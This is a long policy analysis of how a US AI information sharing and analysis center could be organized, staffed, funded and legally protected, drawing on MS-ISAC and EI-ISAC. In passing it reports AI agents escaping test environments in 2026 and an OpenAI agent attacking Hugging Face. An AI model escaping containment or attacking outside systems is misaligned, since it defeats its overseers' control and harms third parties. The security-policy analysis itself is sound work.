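Neither a clearinghouse for bugs nor an ordinary ISAC is suited to handling the discovery that a model could help make a weapon, because there may be nothing to patch and the people who can prepare a defense may work in public health or intelligence. In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a procedure for such discoveries, modeled on the disclosure of software flaws. Anyone who found a dangerous dual-use capability would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that could respond.

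The government has since adopted part of this idea, mostly for hacking. Section 3 of Trump's June order calls for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get early access to strengthen their defenses. Like the 2024 proposal, this gives defenders time to prepare. But officials examine whole models instead of collecting particular discoveries from anyone who makes them, and the tests don't cover biology.

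Trust became a problem ten days after Trump signed the order, when the government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a GovAI researcher who once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went. She concludes that government and companies need a permanent place to assess such cases together, which she calls an AI Threat Fusion Center.

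In a fusion center, analysts from different organizations combine what they know and write joint assessments. For example, an AI developer might notice an account asking about ways to grow a virus, though a student could have asked any one of the questions. Separately, an intelligence agency might learn that a foreign laboratory is buying unusual equipment. Neither observation proves much on its own, but an analyst who could see both might realize that the account belonged to someone at the laboratory. The developer would then know which other questions to watch for.

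Hersman's center would also run classified tests of AI models, advise on whether certain research data was too dangerous to publish, and send warnings during a crisis. It would start with biology. Cyberattacks happen constantly, and companies already have ways to share information about them, but there is no comparable record of attacks with AI-designed pathogens to learn from. Hersman cites a 2025 test in which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. She acknowledges that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

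Companies would want protection before they joined. Hersman proposes barring agencies from using shared information for regulatory punishment or law enforcement. The center would not collect foreign intelligence, and companies would help govern it. She also notes that export control law restricts who may receive information that could help someone build a weapon, so a developer that sends a dangerous finding to the wrong person could face criminal charges. Keeping quiet can therefore be legally safer. A formal center could clarify who is allowed to receive such findings.

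Some of these protections could make the center less effective. Companies would share suspicious patterns and high-risk prompts but not identifiable user logs. The center would therefore lack the internet addresses and payment methods that can link fake accounts in a distillation campaign. If the same suspicious questions appeared at two companies, the center might not be able to tell whether one person had asked them.

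Secrecy is another difficulty, because few company employees would have security clearances and many AI researchers could not get them, since they are not US citizens. Hersman suggests writing versions of reports at lower levels of classification, briefing some people on a single case, and rotating staff between companies and agencies. These arrangements could get a warning to a developer's security chief, but the engineers who have to change the model may need more detail than the shareable version contains.

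Hersman wants to move quickly and warns against waiting for new legal powers. But she also expects that Congress may have to change export control law. A company that had just watched the government withdraw a competitor's model might reasonably want its protections written into law too. The center could open sooner with a few experts with security clearances and a narrow focus on biology, then expand if companies found it useful.

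The June memorandum gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships, and she hoped they would include the center. If the 120 days began when Trump signed the memorandum, they ended in early October. The AI task force's study covers biosecurity, but a study doesn't give companies a permanent channel for classified warnings.

Hersman intends the center to work alongside ISACs, which she sees as better suited to ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Few hospitals or water utilities would have anyone cleared to enter the center, so they would depend on it to declassify a warning and on an organization they already knew to explain how to respond.

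## Who could join, and why companies might hold back

A hospital that uses an AI model and the company that trained it may see different parts of the same attack, but they would want different things from an AI-ISAC. The proposals so far suggest that members could be a few frontier developers, those developers plus the cloud and chip companies they depend on, or everyone who uses AI in critical infrastructure.

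### Three possible memberships

Frontier developers could share information about suspicious accounts, jailbreaks, break-ins and early signs of dangerous capabilities. In return, they would want the same from their rivals, along with the government's intelligence about foreign spies. Six of them already exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum. In a group that small, members soon notice when one of them takes information without sharing any.

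Cloud companies could add evidence that developers lack, such as who logged in to the servers that hold a model's weights. Chipmakers know about flaws in their hardware. Both would want early warning of attacks on their buildings as well as their networks, since Iranian drones have attacked Amazon data centers, according to Johnson. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud businesses and already belong to the Forum, so adding cloud companies and chipmakers would change the membership less than it seems. But a developer may compete with the cloud company it rents computers from, and might not want that company's AI team to read about a break-in at the developer.

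Banks, hospitals and utilities could report what attacks look like in everyday use. If a utility runs a model on its own computers, the developer may have no record of the attack. These members would mostly want quick warnings with clear instructions, which they do not always get now. One organization outside the federal government told GAO, Congress's audit office, that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. Small operators depend especially on free federal information because they can't afford to buy information from private firms, Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025.

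A larger group is harder to trust because each new member adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking any given report. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% in a group of six and about 76% in a group of 140, roughly the size of IT-ISAC. With 5,000 members, a leak is almost certain. The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that members' leaks are independent, which they would not be in practice.

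The same arithmetic makes a large group better at spotting attacks. If each member has a 1% chance of noticing a new attack, a group of six will usually miss it, while a group of 5,000 will almost certainly notice it. The best group size therefore depends on what members are sharing. A list of malicious addresses does little harm if it leaks, so it makes sense to send it to thousands of members, but details of how a company guards its model weights should stay with a few.

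A center could admit many members and still keep some channels closed, as FS-ISAC does for companies under attack. Someone would have to decide which reports stay in the closed channels. Developers would have a reason to keep too much there, because they could lose customers if a warning about a flaw in their model went out more widely.

### Applicants who are hard to place

Companies that publish their models' weights would be useful members. Unlike other developers, they don't need to worry about theft of the weights, because anyone can download them. But they can't see how people use copies running on other computers, and they can't force anyone to install a safer version. If a center learned of a serious flaw in an open model, it would have to warn the companies using the model without telling attackers, and it might not know who those companies are.

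Small firms have fewer people to read alerts and less to report, so larger members may think they add security risk and contribute little. But a startup that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may be the first to notice an attack on it. A center could let small firms report incidents and receive alerts without giving them access to the most sensitive discussions.

Independent researchers found some of the AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 before the developers disclosed them. Full membership may not suit either researchers or the center, because researchers have no network to defend and usually want to publish, which may conflict with the center's confidentiality rules. A simpler arrangement would be for the center to accept researchers' reports and agree with them on a publication date. The developer would have to promise not to sue them for testing its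 model in good faith, since the center can't make that promise on its behalf.

Foreign companies raise a different problem, because members may suspect that a foreign government could read whatever they share. IT-ISAC reviews foreign applicants and rejects those from some countries. A similar rule would presumably let a British bank join an AI-ISAC and keep out the Chinese developers that federal agencies accuse of distilling American models. However, some American companies, including Hugging Face, have used those developers' open models. If someone found a flaw in one, American users would want to know, and its Chinese developer would probably be best placed to fix it. The center could report the flaw to the developer without admitting the developer as a member.

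### The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

The finance and water centers could recruit from companies that already knew they belonged to the same industry. AI has no such defined group, because its developers also sell search engines, cloud services and office software, and its users work in every industry. Because AI is not a critical infrastructure sector, no agency is responsible for deciding which AI companies matter most.

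The August 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov wrote, would provide a list. They define the AI sector as the organizations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. It has four parts:

- developers' models, weights and specialized software
- data centers and the hardware in them
- the design and manufacture of AI chips
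- the platforms that deliver models to customers

Power lines or fiber cables built specifically for AI computing would also count, but a bank that uses a chatbot would remain in the financial sector. The proposed sector therefore resembles the middle membership option (developers plus cloud and chip companies). A center limited to that sector would leave out most of the infrastructure operators the Action Plan was meant to help. The "main purpose" test would also cause arguments. Google's main business is advertising, so officials might have to include its data centers and AI laboratory but not the whole company.

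Kelly and Maksimov also want CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to classify AI systems by how advanced they are, where companies use them and what harm they could do. Officials would use the results to decide which companies belong in the sector. The agency leading the sector would identify the most important companies and give them priority for federal help.

#### Space and biotechnology as precedents

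CISA proposed evaluating two other industries as possible new critical infrastructure sectors, space systems and the bioeconomy (the part of the economy based on biotechnology). President Joe Biden added neither when he renewed the list of sectors in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

Kelly and Maksimov argue that AI is a stronger candidate for its own sector than space or the bioeconomy. No agency regulates AI's risks across the industry, whereas the Defense Department and the Federal Communications Commission already oversee much of the space industry. AI also faces distinctive dangers, such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights. They make a good case that AI's risks differ more from existing ones than the bioeconomy's did. Their case is weaker on space, because officials rejected a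 space sector on the grounds that space technology was spread across other sectors, and Kelly and Maksimov themselves argue that AI is becoming part of nearly all of them.

Johnson also interviewed Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. But he warned against simply adding a sector and telling it to work like the others, because the existing 16 are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning." Designation would give an AI-ISAC a list of companies to invite, but some sectors that are already designated still don't work well with the government.

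Designation could also make some companies more cautious. Kelly and Maksimov want the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act to cover AI companies. This 2022 law requires certain companies to report attacks and ransom payments to the government. A developer might then see little reason to share more than the law requires. That effect would not be immediate, because the government has not finished the rule implementing the requirement. The draft went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, a year after its legal deadline, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

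### ANCHOR-CI, the government's new advisory councils

The government could bring AI companies into its security partnerships without waiting for the president to create a sector. In July 2026, Homeland Security set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), a system of councils in which companies and officials discuss threats. It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the department had disbanded in March 2025.

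CIPAC's main attraction was confidentiality. Federal law generally requires advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public, but successive Homeland Security secretaries exempted CIPAC, so companies could discuss weaknesses in their systems with officials in private.

Several industries pulled back when that protection disappeared. Industry representatives told Cybersecurity Dive that the oil and gas industry had stopped giving the government the results of its cybersecurity working groups and had canceled a spring meeting. The telecommunications industry paused research on using AI to analyze threats and froze a project with the National Security Agency. Most of these sources were anonymous, and CISA was losing staff at the same time, which also disrupted its work with companies. But the oil and gas industry specifically said it would not share the material until it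 had CIPAC's protections back.

ANCHOR-CI has four types of council, covering single sectors, issues that cross sectors, industries and regions. CISA manages the system and appoints its members from companies, trade associations and other groups, according to CyberScoop. The councils send advice to the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director, according to a summary in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). The arrangement will last two years unless the secretary extends it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

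Matt Hayden, the former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors. So CISA could put OpenAI in the IT sector without deciding whether AI should have its own sector. An industry council for AI developers might be another way to start.

It is unclear which of CIPAC's legal protections ANCHOR-CI keeps. FDD (2026) welcomed the new system as a return to trusted coordination between government and industry, while Kolasky said it was an open question whether the new system would improve on the old one. Before letting anyone discuss a break-in at a meeting, a developer's lawyers would want to know whether the public could request records of it. Law enforcement and intelligence officials may also take part, which would help companies that want the government's intelligence but worry those that fear an investigation.

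ANCHOR-CI's job is to discuss threats and make recommendations. It could help the government decide which AI companies to work with, but it would not replace an AI-ISAC. The bank and the water utility in the earlier example would need a same-day warning about the hidden sentence, and their rivals and suppliers would need a way to reply.

### Legal risks and the 2015 information-sharing law

Besides the antitrust risk of talking to rivals, companies' lawyers worry about lawsuits and regulators. Customers or investors might sue over a breach and use the company's own report as evidence. An agency that receives the report might use it to punish the company or might have to release it to the public.

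The 2015 information-sharing law reduces these risks for companies that follow its rules. They can share threat information with each other and with the government without breaking antitrust law. The law also protects them from lawsuits over sharing this information and over monitoring their own networks. Companies must remove personal details before sharing, and the shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The law doesn't protect companies from lawsuits over poor security.

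It is less certain how the federal cyber information-sharing law applies to AI, because Congress wrote it before generative AI and did not mention AI specifically. A file hash from an attack on a developer's network is an ordinary threat indicator, but a distillation campaign is harder to classify because the distillers don't break in. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI needs, but he would still like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation.

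The law has lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026. As of late November 2026, it was due to expire again on December 11. A provision in the House's defense bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 industry groups have asked negotiators to keep that provision, according to Bureaucracy Times. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also bar officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His objection isn't about how well the law protects threat sharing, so better evidence about its effects probably wouldn't end the dispute.

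#### Did the law increase sharing?

The evidence is mixed and mostly descriptive. MeriTalk quotes a GAO finding that policies under the law "have positively contributed" to sharing between federal agencies and others. But in GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders. Both can be true if sharing has grown but not by enough.

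The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favors decentralized security, argues that the law failed, citing figures for CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, leaving 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. The number of indicators rose that year, but a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Many recipients ignored the indicators because they came without enough context to act on.

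These figures count seriously against CISA's system, but they are much weaker evidence about the legal protections. Banks that share through FS-ISAC, or developers that compare suspicious accounts, may never use the system. The Congressional Research Service also points out that Homeland Security had started building the system under other legal powers before Congress passed the law. The system could therefore have declined even if the protections encouraged sharing elsewhere.

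The Internet Governance Project also calls the antitrust danger a myth, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said for over two decades that properly designed threat sharing is legal. That should reassure companies exchanging malicious addresses. But an agency's policy does not stop a private company from suing, and AI developers may want to share details about their models that are closer to trade secrets.

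The two lapses are a better test because the protections disappeared while most of the sharing organizations stayed the same. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding. This suggests that established groups can keep sharing for a while on trust and contracts, and that a new AI-ISAC would be more vulnerable to a lapse.

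But both lapses were short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the law. Congress did so retroactively in February 2026, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. ISACs could improve the evidence by publishing weekly counts of the reports they received before, during and after the lapses, with separate counts for old and new members.

The reaction to CIPAC's end was much stronger than anything Daniel described. One likely reason is that companies had talked directly to officials under CIPAC, so losing its confidentiality exposed them to public disclosure. By contrast, members of a private center still had their contracts with each other when the 2015 law lapsed. If this explanation is right, an AI-ISAC run by Homeland Security would depend more on legal protection than one run by its members.

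### A small group or a broad one

Each option for what to build assumes different members and depends on someone behaving in a way that nobody has yet tested well:

| Option | Expected members | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A new center led by Homeland Security | Developers and infrastructure operators | Developers confide in a group that includes officials and many of their customers |
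| The existing sector centers | Mostly companies that use AI | Developers join IT-ISAC or send warnings to the other centers |
| Exchanges run by the AI industry | Developers, perhaps with more companies later | Developers see most important attacks and warn the people outside who need to know |
| A federal clearinghouse | Anyone with a software flaw to report | Software makers and operators act on what they receive |
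| A fusion center for classified threats | A few people with security clearances | Officials declassify warnings in time for others to use them |

Events in 2026 support both a small membership and a broad one. Developers found the distillation campaigns in their own account records, and a hospital could have added almost nothing. But Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agent attacked, was outside the Forum, and so were the researchers who discovered some of the other breakouts. A group limited to developers would have lacked some of the evidence about these incidents and could not have warned every victim.

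A review of several dozen serious incidents could show whether the AI-ISAC needs members beyond AI developers. For each incident, investigators would record who first had evidence of the attack, who needed a warning and how much harm a leak would have done. A small group of developers would be enough if they usually had the evidence and could fix the problem themselves, but it would keep missing the first signs of attacks if those usually came from customers or researchers.

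The Forum could test trust more directly through its plan to share with nonmembers, by admitting a few companies at a time and comparing how much the original six share before and after each group joins. It would be better to track the fraction of discovered attacks that members report to the others than the number of reports, which would rise in a month with more attacks. If that fraction fell as newcomers joined, the six would have a good reason to keep their most sensitive discussions to themselves.

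## Who would pay and who would be in charge

For about 20 years, the Department of Homeland Security helped pay for the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), an information sharing center for state and local governments. In 2018, the department also began funding the Elections Infrastructure ISAC (EI-ISAC) for election offices. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs both. The Trump administration withdrew the money in 2025, so the two centers are the best evidence of how an AI-ISAC might fare if it depended on federal funding.

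### What the federal money bought

MS-ISAC started in the early 2000s and began receiving federal support in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). It opened to local and tribal governments in 2010, when it joined the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, according to the center's *MS-ISAC Reaches 1,000th Member*. A town or school district could join for free and call a security operations center at any hour for help with an attack. Members also received alerts, intrusion sensors, and a service that blocks connections to known malicious sites. Membership reached 10,000 at the end of 2020 and 14,000 in 2022, according to the center's *The MS-ISAC Is Now More Than 14K Members Strong!* (2022).

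EI-ISAC opened in February 2018, 13 months after the government designated election systems as critical infrastructure, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Impact of cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2025). Every election office that joined also became a member of MS-ISAC. EI-ISAC covered physical dangers, such as bomb threats, as well as hacking. On Election Day it ran an online meeting where officials from different states could warn each other as problems arose. In 2024, warnings from the center let Maine block harmful websites before anyone could use them against its election offices, according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?*

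CISA paid for EI-ISAC, but an executive committee and the members guided it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing & Analysis Center*. Formally, that arrangement seems to balance the roles of the government and the members.

Published figures for the federal contribution to MS-ISAC differ. Cybersecurity Dive puts its funding agreement at $48.5 million a year, which would make the $10 million that CISA canceled in March 2025 about a fifth of the total. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) describes the same $10 million as about half of MS-ISAC's budget. The larger total may include services, such as the sensors, that the association did not count.

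### How the funding ended

The administration withdrew the money in stages. In February 2025 it took back about $1 million, which effectively shut down EI-ISAC. CISA (2025) wrote to Representative Joseph Morelle that the center's work "no longer effectuates Department priorities." The agency had been reviewing its past work on false information about elections, as part of its response to a presidential order on censorship. It had also paused all its election security activities. CISA added that the Center for Internet Security could run EI-ISAC with other money, but the nonprofit posted a notice that it no longer supported EI-ISAC.

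On March 6, CISA canceled funding for ten categories of MS-ISAC's work, including threat analysis, incident response and training, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. A CISA spokesperson told The Record that the cuts would "eliminate redundancies" and let the agency focus on its most important work. In August the government barred states and localities from spending federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC dues. The rest of the funding ended when the agreement expired on September 30.

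CISA presented the change as a move to direct support through grants, free security scans and regional advisers. Nick Andersen, who described the AI-ISAC memo four months later, said the agency was "putting the power directly into the hands of our state and local partners."

John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the claim of redundancy came from a rushed, AI-assisted spending review by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Gilligan sent CISA a detailed rebuttal and got no answer. Robert Beach, a Florida city official on MS-ISAC's executive committee, said MS-ISAC supplied more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence that CISA distributes. Both men have a stake in MS-ISAC, but an unnamed CISA employee said the agency had "nothing new" to offer soon in place of the lost services.

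Election officials complained about a lack of communication from CISA as well as about money. CISA staff dropped out of a security tour of two Arizona counties in mid-February, and Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state, described "complete radio silence" from all but one of the staff, according to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025). Pennsylvania's State Department said rural areas could not replace the federal services on their own.

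### What happened to members and services

The Center for Internet Security kept MS-ISAC running with about $1 million a month of its own money and began charging dues in June 2025. When the last federal funding ended, the price for the smallest governments, those with budgets under $25 million, rose by $500, to $1,495 a year. Increases for larger governments ranged from $1,500 to $12,495.

MS-ISAC membership fell about 70%, from 18,574 organizations on the day federal funding ended to 5,618 in mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). About 2,700 of the remaining members were local bodies with their own memberships, and 2,895 were organizations covered by statewide memberships that 15 states had bought. By November, NACo counted 16 states with these memberships.

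Much of the decline was due to price. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, taking nearly 500 local organizations with it, and many other states had already fixed their budgets for the year. But Kentucky reviewed its own security programs and concluded that membership was not worth the cost, which gives some support to the government's claim that the center's services were redundant. Gilligan argues that local governments would not spend scarce money on services they could get free from CISA. This is a fair point about the members that stayed, but it hardly applies to the thousands that left.

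Free membership does not get everyone to join, either. The Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together* reports that more than 25,000 local bodies are eligible through statewide memberships. If the June count is comparable, only about one in nine had joined. A town with one overworked IT employee may not have time to sign up for alerts or read them.

The center also has fewer staff and has automated some of its work with new members. It still collects data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, both down slightly. Gilligan says the information is as good as before, although he had earlier expected a small drop in quality. Nonmembers can still read its security advisories, typically within 72 hours of members getting them by email, and versions of its finished analysis about two weeks later. Those delays may be acceptable for general advice, but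 they are too long when an attack is already spreading.

EI-ISAC came back in a reduced form. During the November 2025 elections, it could not hold its live meeting because Homeland Security had provided the platform, so it sent updated reports every two hours instead. About 500 election offices had signed up for paid membership by then, according to Paul Lux, a Florida elections supervisor. Lux told Governing that finding another $1,000 was "nearly impossible" for some small offices.

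The funding rules also kept changing. Earlier in 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which helps run the cybersecurity grants, let governments use them to buy individual services from MS-ISAC but not membership. The agency said it could not match the price of a membership to the cost of each service, according to StateScoop. By mid-October, grants could pay for membership too, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. In June, Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill to restore MS-ISAC's own funding, according to *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

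In September 2026 the nonprofit announced its pilot with OpenAI, in which governments will use the company's technology to find security flaws and help fix them. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees, so there is plenty of work for such tools. But finding more flaws will not help a town that has nobody to repair them, and the pilot doesn't replace the income that MS-ISAC lost. The pilot does show that a frontier developer will work with a center that serves small public bodies, at least when the work involves its own product.

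#### What nobody has measured

The fall in membership, the staff cuts and the loss of the Election Day meeting have already happened, but most of the warnings about security are still predictions. Beach expected critical infrastructure to become "far more exposed," and associations of cities, counties and state technology officials warned of more successful attacks on small communities. These predictions are plausible, but the evidence so far does not show that governments outside MS-ISAC suffer more breaches than members.

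An election security center reported limited threats on November 3, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). That also doesn't settle the matter, because attackers might have stayed away for other reasons, or officials might have missed intrusions that fuller information sharing would have caught.

Researchers could learn more from states' different choices about MS-ISAC. Washington left for budget reasons, while neighboring Oregon signed up for a statewide membership. A study could compare how often cyberattacks interrupted courts, schools and water systems in the two states before and after October 2025. It would have to use publicly known outages or insurance claims, because governments that leave the center also stop reporting to it. Two states would be too few for a firm answer, but the study could add several others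 that also left or joined for budget reasons.

### Three ways to fund a center

Members' dues could fund an AI-ISAC, as they do FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC. The government could instead give a nonprofit a grant to run the center, as it did with MS-ISAC. Or an agency could run it with its own staff, which would be closer to Gold Eagle, which Treasury leads.

| | Member dues | Federal grant to a nonprofit | Government-run service |
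|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | Members, often with more say for those that pay more | The nonprofit and its members, within the work the agency will fund | The agency |
| Who sees raw reports | The center's staff, and others if the reporting member agrees | The center's staff, and the agency if the agreement provides for it | Agency staff, and other agencies where the law allows |
| What a new administration can do | Withhold government intelligence | End the grant | Shrink or stop the service |
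| Who is priced out | Small organizations, unless somebody subsidizes them | Almost nobody while the grant lasts | Almost nobody while the service lasts |

MS-ISAC's members gained more formal control once they had to pay. An interim board of member volunteers is now rewriting the center's charter to suit member funding, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Interim Member Governance Board*. Members had guided the center before, but they could not stop CISA from canceling the funding for ten categories of work. Relying on dues protects them from such cancellations but excludes many of the governments that needed the most help.

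Whoever pays for a center does not automatically get to read its members' reports. A North Dakota official who had hoped to buy a statewide membership told StateScoop that MS-ISAC did not show the state how its local governments had scored in security reviews. Local officials may answer more honestly if the state can't see their scores. If the government paid for an AI-ISAC, AI developers would probably want a similar rule written into the grant agreement before anyone reported a break-in.

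CISA's election services suggest that a government-run center would be no safer from politics than a grant-funded one. In March 2025 the agency promised that election officials would still get security assessments and practice exercises. But before the 2026 midterms, several secretaries of state said that live exercises and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, had not been available. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testing, according to Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026). Homeland Security had promised an election security plan by mid-August but released it in late September. In *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026), some officials said the help came too late, though Arizona still planned to accept it.

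When the grant ended, MS-ISAC's parent nonprofit could use income from selling security products to cover the center's costs while members decided whether to pay. If CISA ran an AI-ISAC and then lost interest, no outside organization would have the staff, software or member contact details to keep it running.

### An illustrative budget

This example uses invented staffing and cost figures for an AI-ISAC with 30 employees to show how the choice of who pays affects who has control. Ten employees would be analysts, enough to keep two on duty for all 168 hours of the week if each works about 35 hours. Another ten would be specialists who investigate attacks on models, five would be engineers who run the data feeds, and five would handle management, legal work and member services. At $400,000 per employee, including overhead, the center would cost $12 million a year. The per-employee figure is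 reasonable, since FS-ISAC takes in about $450,000 per employee. The Center for Internet Security was subsidizing MS-ISAC at the same rate of $12 million a year in 2025.

| Members | Number | Dues each | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1: developers only** | | | | |
| Large AI developers | 10 | $1,200,000 | $12 million | 100% |
| **Option 2: tiered dues** | | | | |
| Large AI developers | 10 | $500,000 | $5 million | 42% |
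| Cloud, chip and large infrastructure companies | 40 | $100,000 | $4 million | 33% |
| Smaller companies and utilities | 150 | $20,000 | $3 million | 25% |

Companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing could easily pay $1.2 million. But under the first option, each developer would pay for three of the center's 30 employees. If one left in anger over a warning about its model, the center would have to cut those three jobs or charge the other nine developers $133,000 more each. The center's director would know this when deciding whether to send the warning. The developers would also decide how much staff time went to warning hospitals and utilities, which would have no vote.

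If the center had 200 members, losing one developer would cut its income by about 4%. If votes were proportional to dues, the ten developers would need the support of at least 11 of the 40 companies in the middle tier for a majority. If each member had one vote, the 150 smallest could outvote everyone else. The developers, which hold most of the evidence about attacks on their models, might then keep it to themselves. FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC both give members that pay more greater influence over the board, and an AI-ISAC would probably have to do the same.

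The $20,000 fee would still exclude many small utilities. At MS-ISAC's lowest rate of $1,495, the 150 small members together would pay $224,250 a year, too little to employ one person. If the developers covered the shortfall of about $2.8 million, they would pay 65% of the budget and could expect to get their way on most decisions. A discount for small members could therefore leave them with less influence.

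The government could cover the $2.8 million instead. If a later administration canceled the grant, the center would have to cut the equivalent of seven employees or raise its small members' dues. But the other 23 employees could continue their work, and the developers would still have a place to compare reports. MS-ISAC had no comparable income from dues when it began to lose its federal money.

### Andersen's "right balance"

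Andersen said in February 2026 that the AI-ISAC needed the right balance between government and industry leadership. MS-ISAC's record suggests that this balance depends on more than board seats. A nonprofit managed that center with federal money and a committee of its members, but one agency could still end most of the arrangement within seven months. Companies deciding whether to join an AI-ISAC therefore have reason to ask what would happen if the government left.

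Judging by the record, members should pay for the center's core staff, and a federal grant should pay only for small operators to take part. The government could also contribute in ways that don't put the payroll at risk, such as sending threat intelligence and lending staff. Gilligan told Governing that federal agencies kept sharing threat information with his organization after they stopped paying it. The center should also own the software it depends on in an emergency. EI-ISAC lost its Election Day meeting because it relied on Homeland Security's platform.

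Congress could make a federal contribution more dependable by requiring it by law, as Warner's bill would do for MS-ISAC. That would stop an agency from dropping the work when its priorities changed. But Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and developers might worry that a center created by law would later gain the power to demand reports from them.

During the 2025 withdrawal, Andersen defended replacing a shared center with direct federal services, which might make companies doubt his commitment to a center that industry helps lead. But he also spoke of sharing responsibility with the people who use the services, which could reasonably mean that frontier developers cover their own costs.

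#### What the elections case does not show

MS-ISAC's loss of members suggests that dues could deter the water utilities, small hospitals and local governments that the Action Plan wanted to protect. Many of them are the same kinds of organizations that left MS-ISAC, and some are former members. The loss is poor evidence that large AI developers would abandon a center that charged them, because they can afford dues and county election offices often cannot.

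Elections were also an unusually political subject. CISA's review of its election work grew out of a dispute over online speech, not malware. An AI-ISAC might avoid that kind of dispute, but MS-ISAC also lost its funding, even though most of its work had no connection with elections. The administration's confrontation with Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that AI security can become political just as quickly.

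Finally, county clerks in different states don't compete for customers, so a clerk who reports a break-in loses nothing to the others and may get help. We can't infer from election offices' willingness to share through a federally funded center whether competitors such as OpenAI and Google would do the same. In 2025, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cybersecurity findings after losing a promise of confidentiality, and that reaction is probably a better guide to how the two companies would behave.

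## What it would handle: model flaws, intrusions or both

An AI-ISAC could accept reports of intrusions, in which someone breaks into the systems of an AI developer or user. It could also accept reports of model vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in how a model behaves. This choice would affect who joined, because competitors may be willing to share some kinds of security information long before they share others. ISACs have handled intrusions for decades, but their usual method of warning many members quickly works poorly for model vulnerabilities.

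### Why intrusions fit an ISAC better than model flaws

An intrusion usually leaves indicators that other members can search for, even if they know little about the victim's systems. These indicators soon go out of date, so leaking them later does little harm. An intrusion also has an obvious victim, who knows roughly what happened and can decide whom to tell.

Model flaws are harder to deal with, partly because there may be no patch. An engineer can repair ordinary software by finding and rewriting the faulty code, but a developer usually can't trace a model's weakness to a few of its billions of weights. Retraining or filtering may reduce the problem, but a slightly different request might still exploit the flaw.

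It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, notes that models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. The same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the developer's fix does nothing. A tester who tries the attack 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time. The tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

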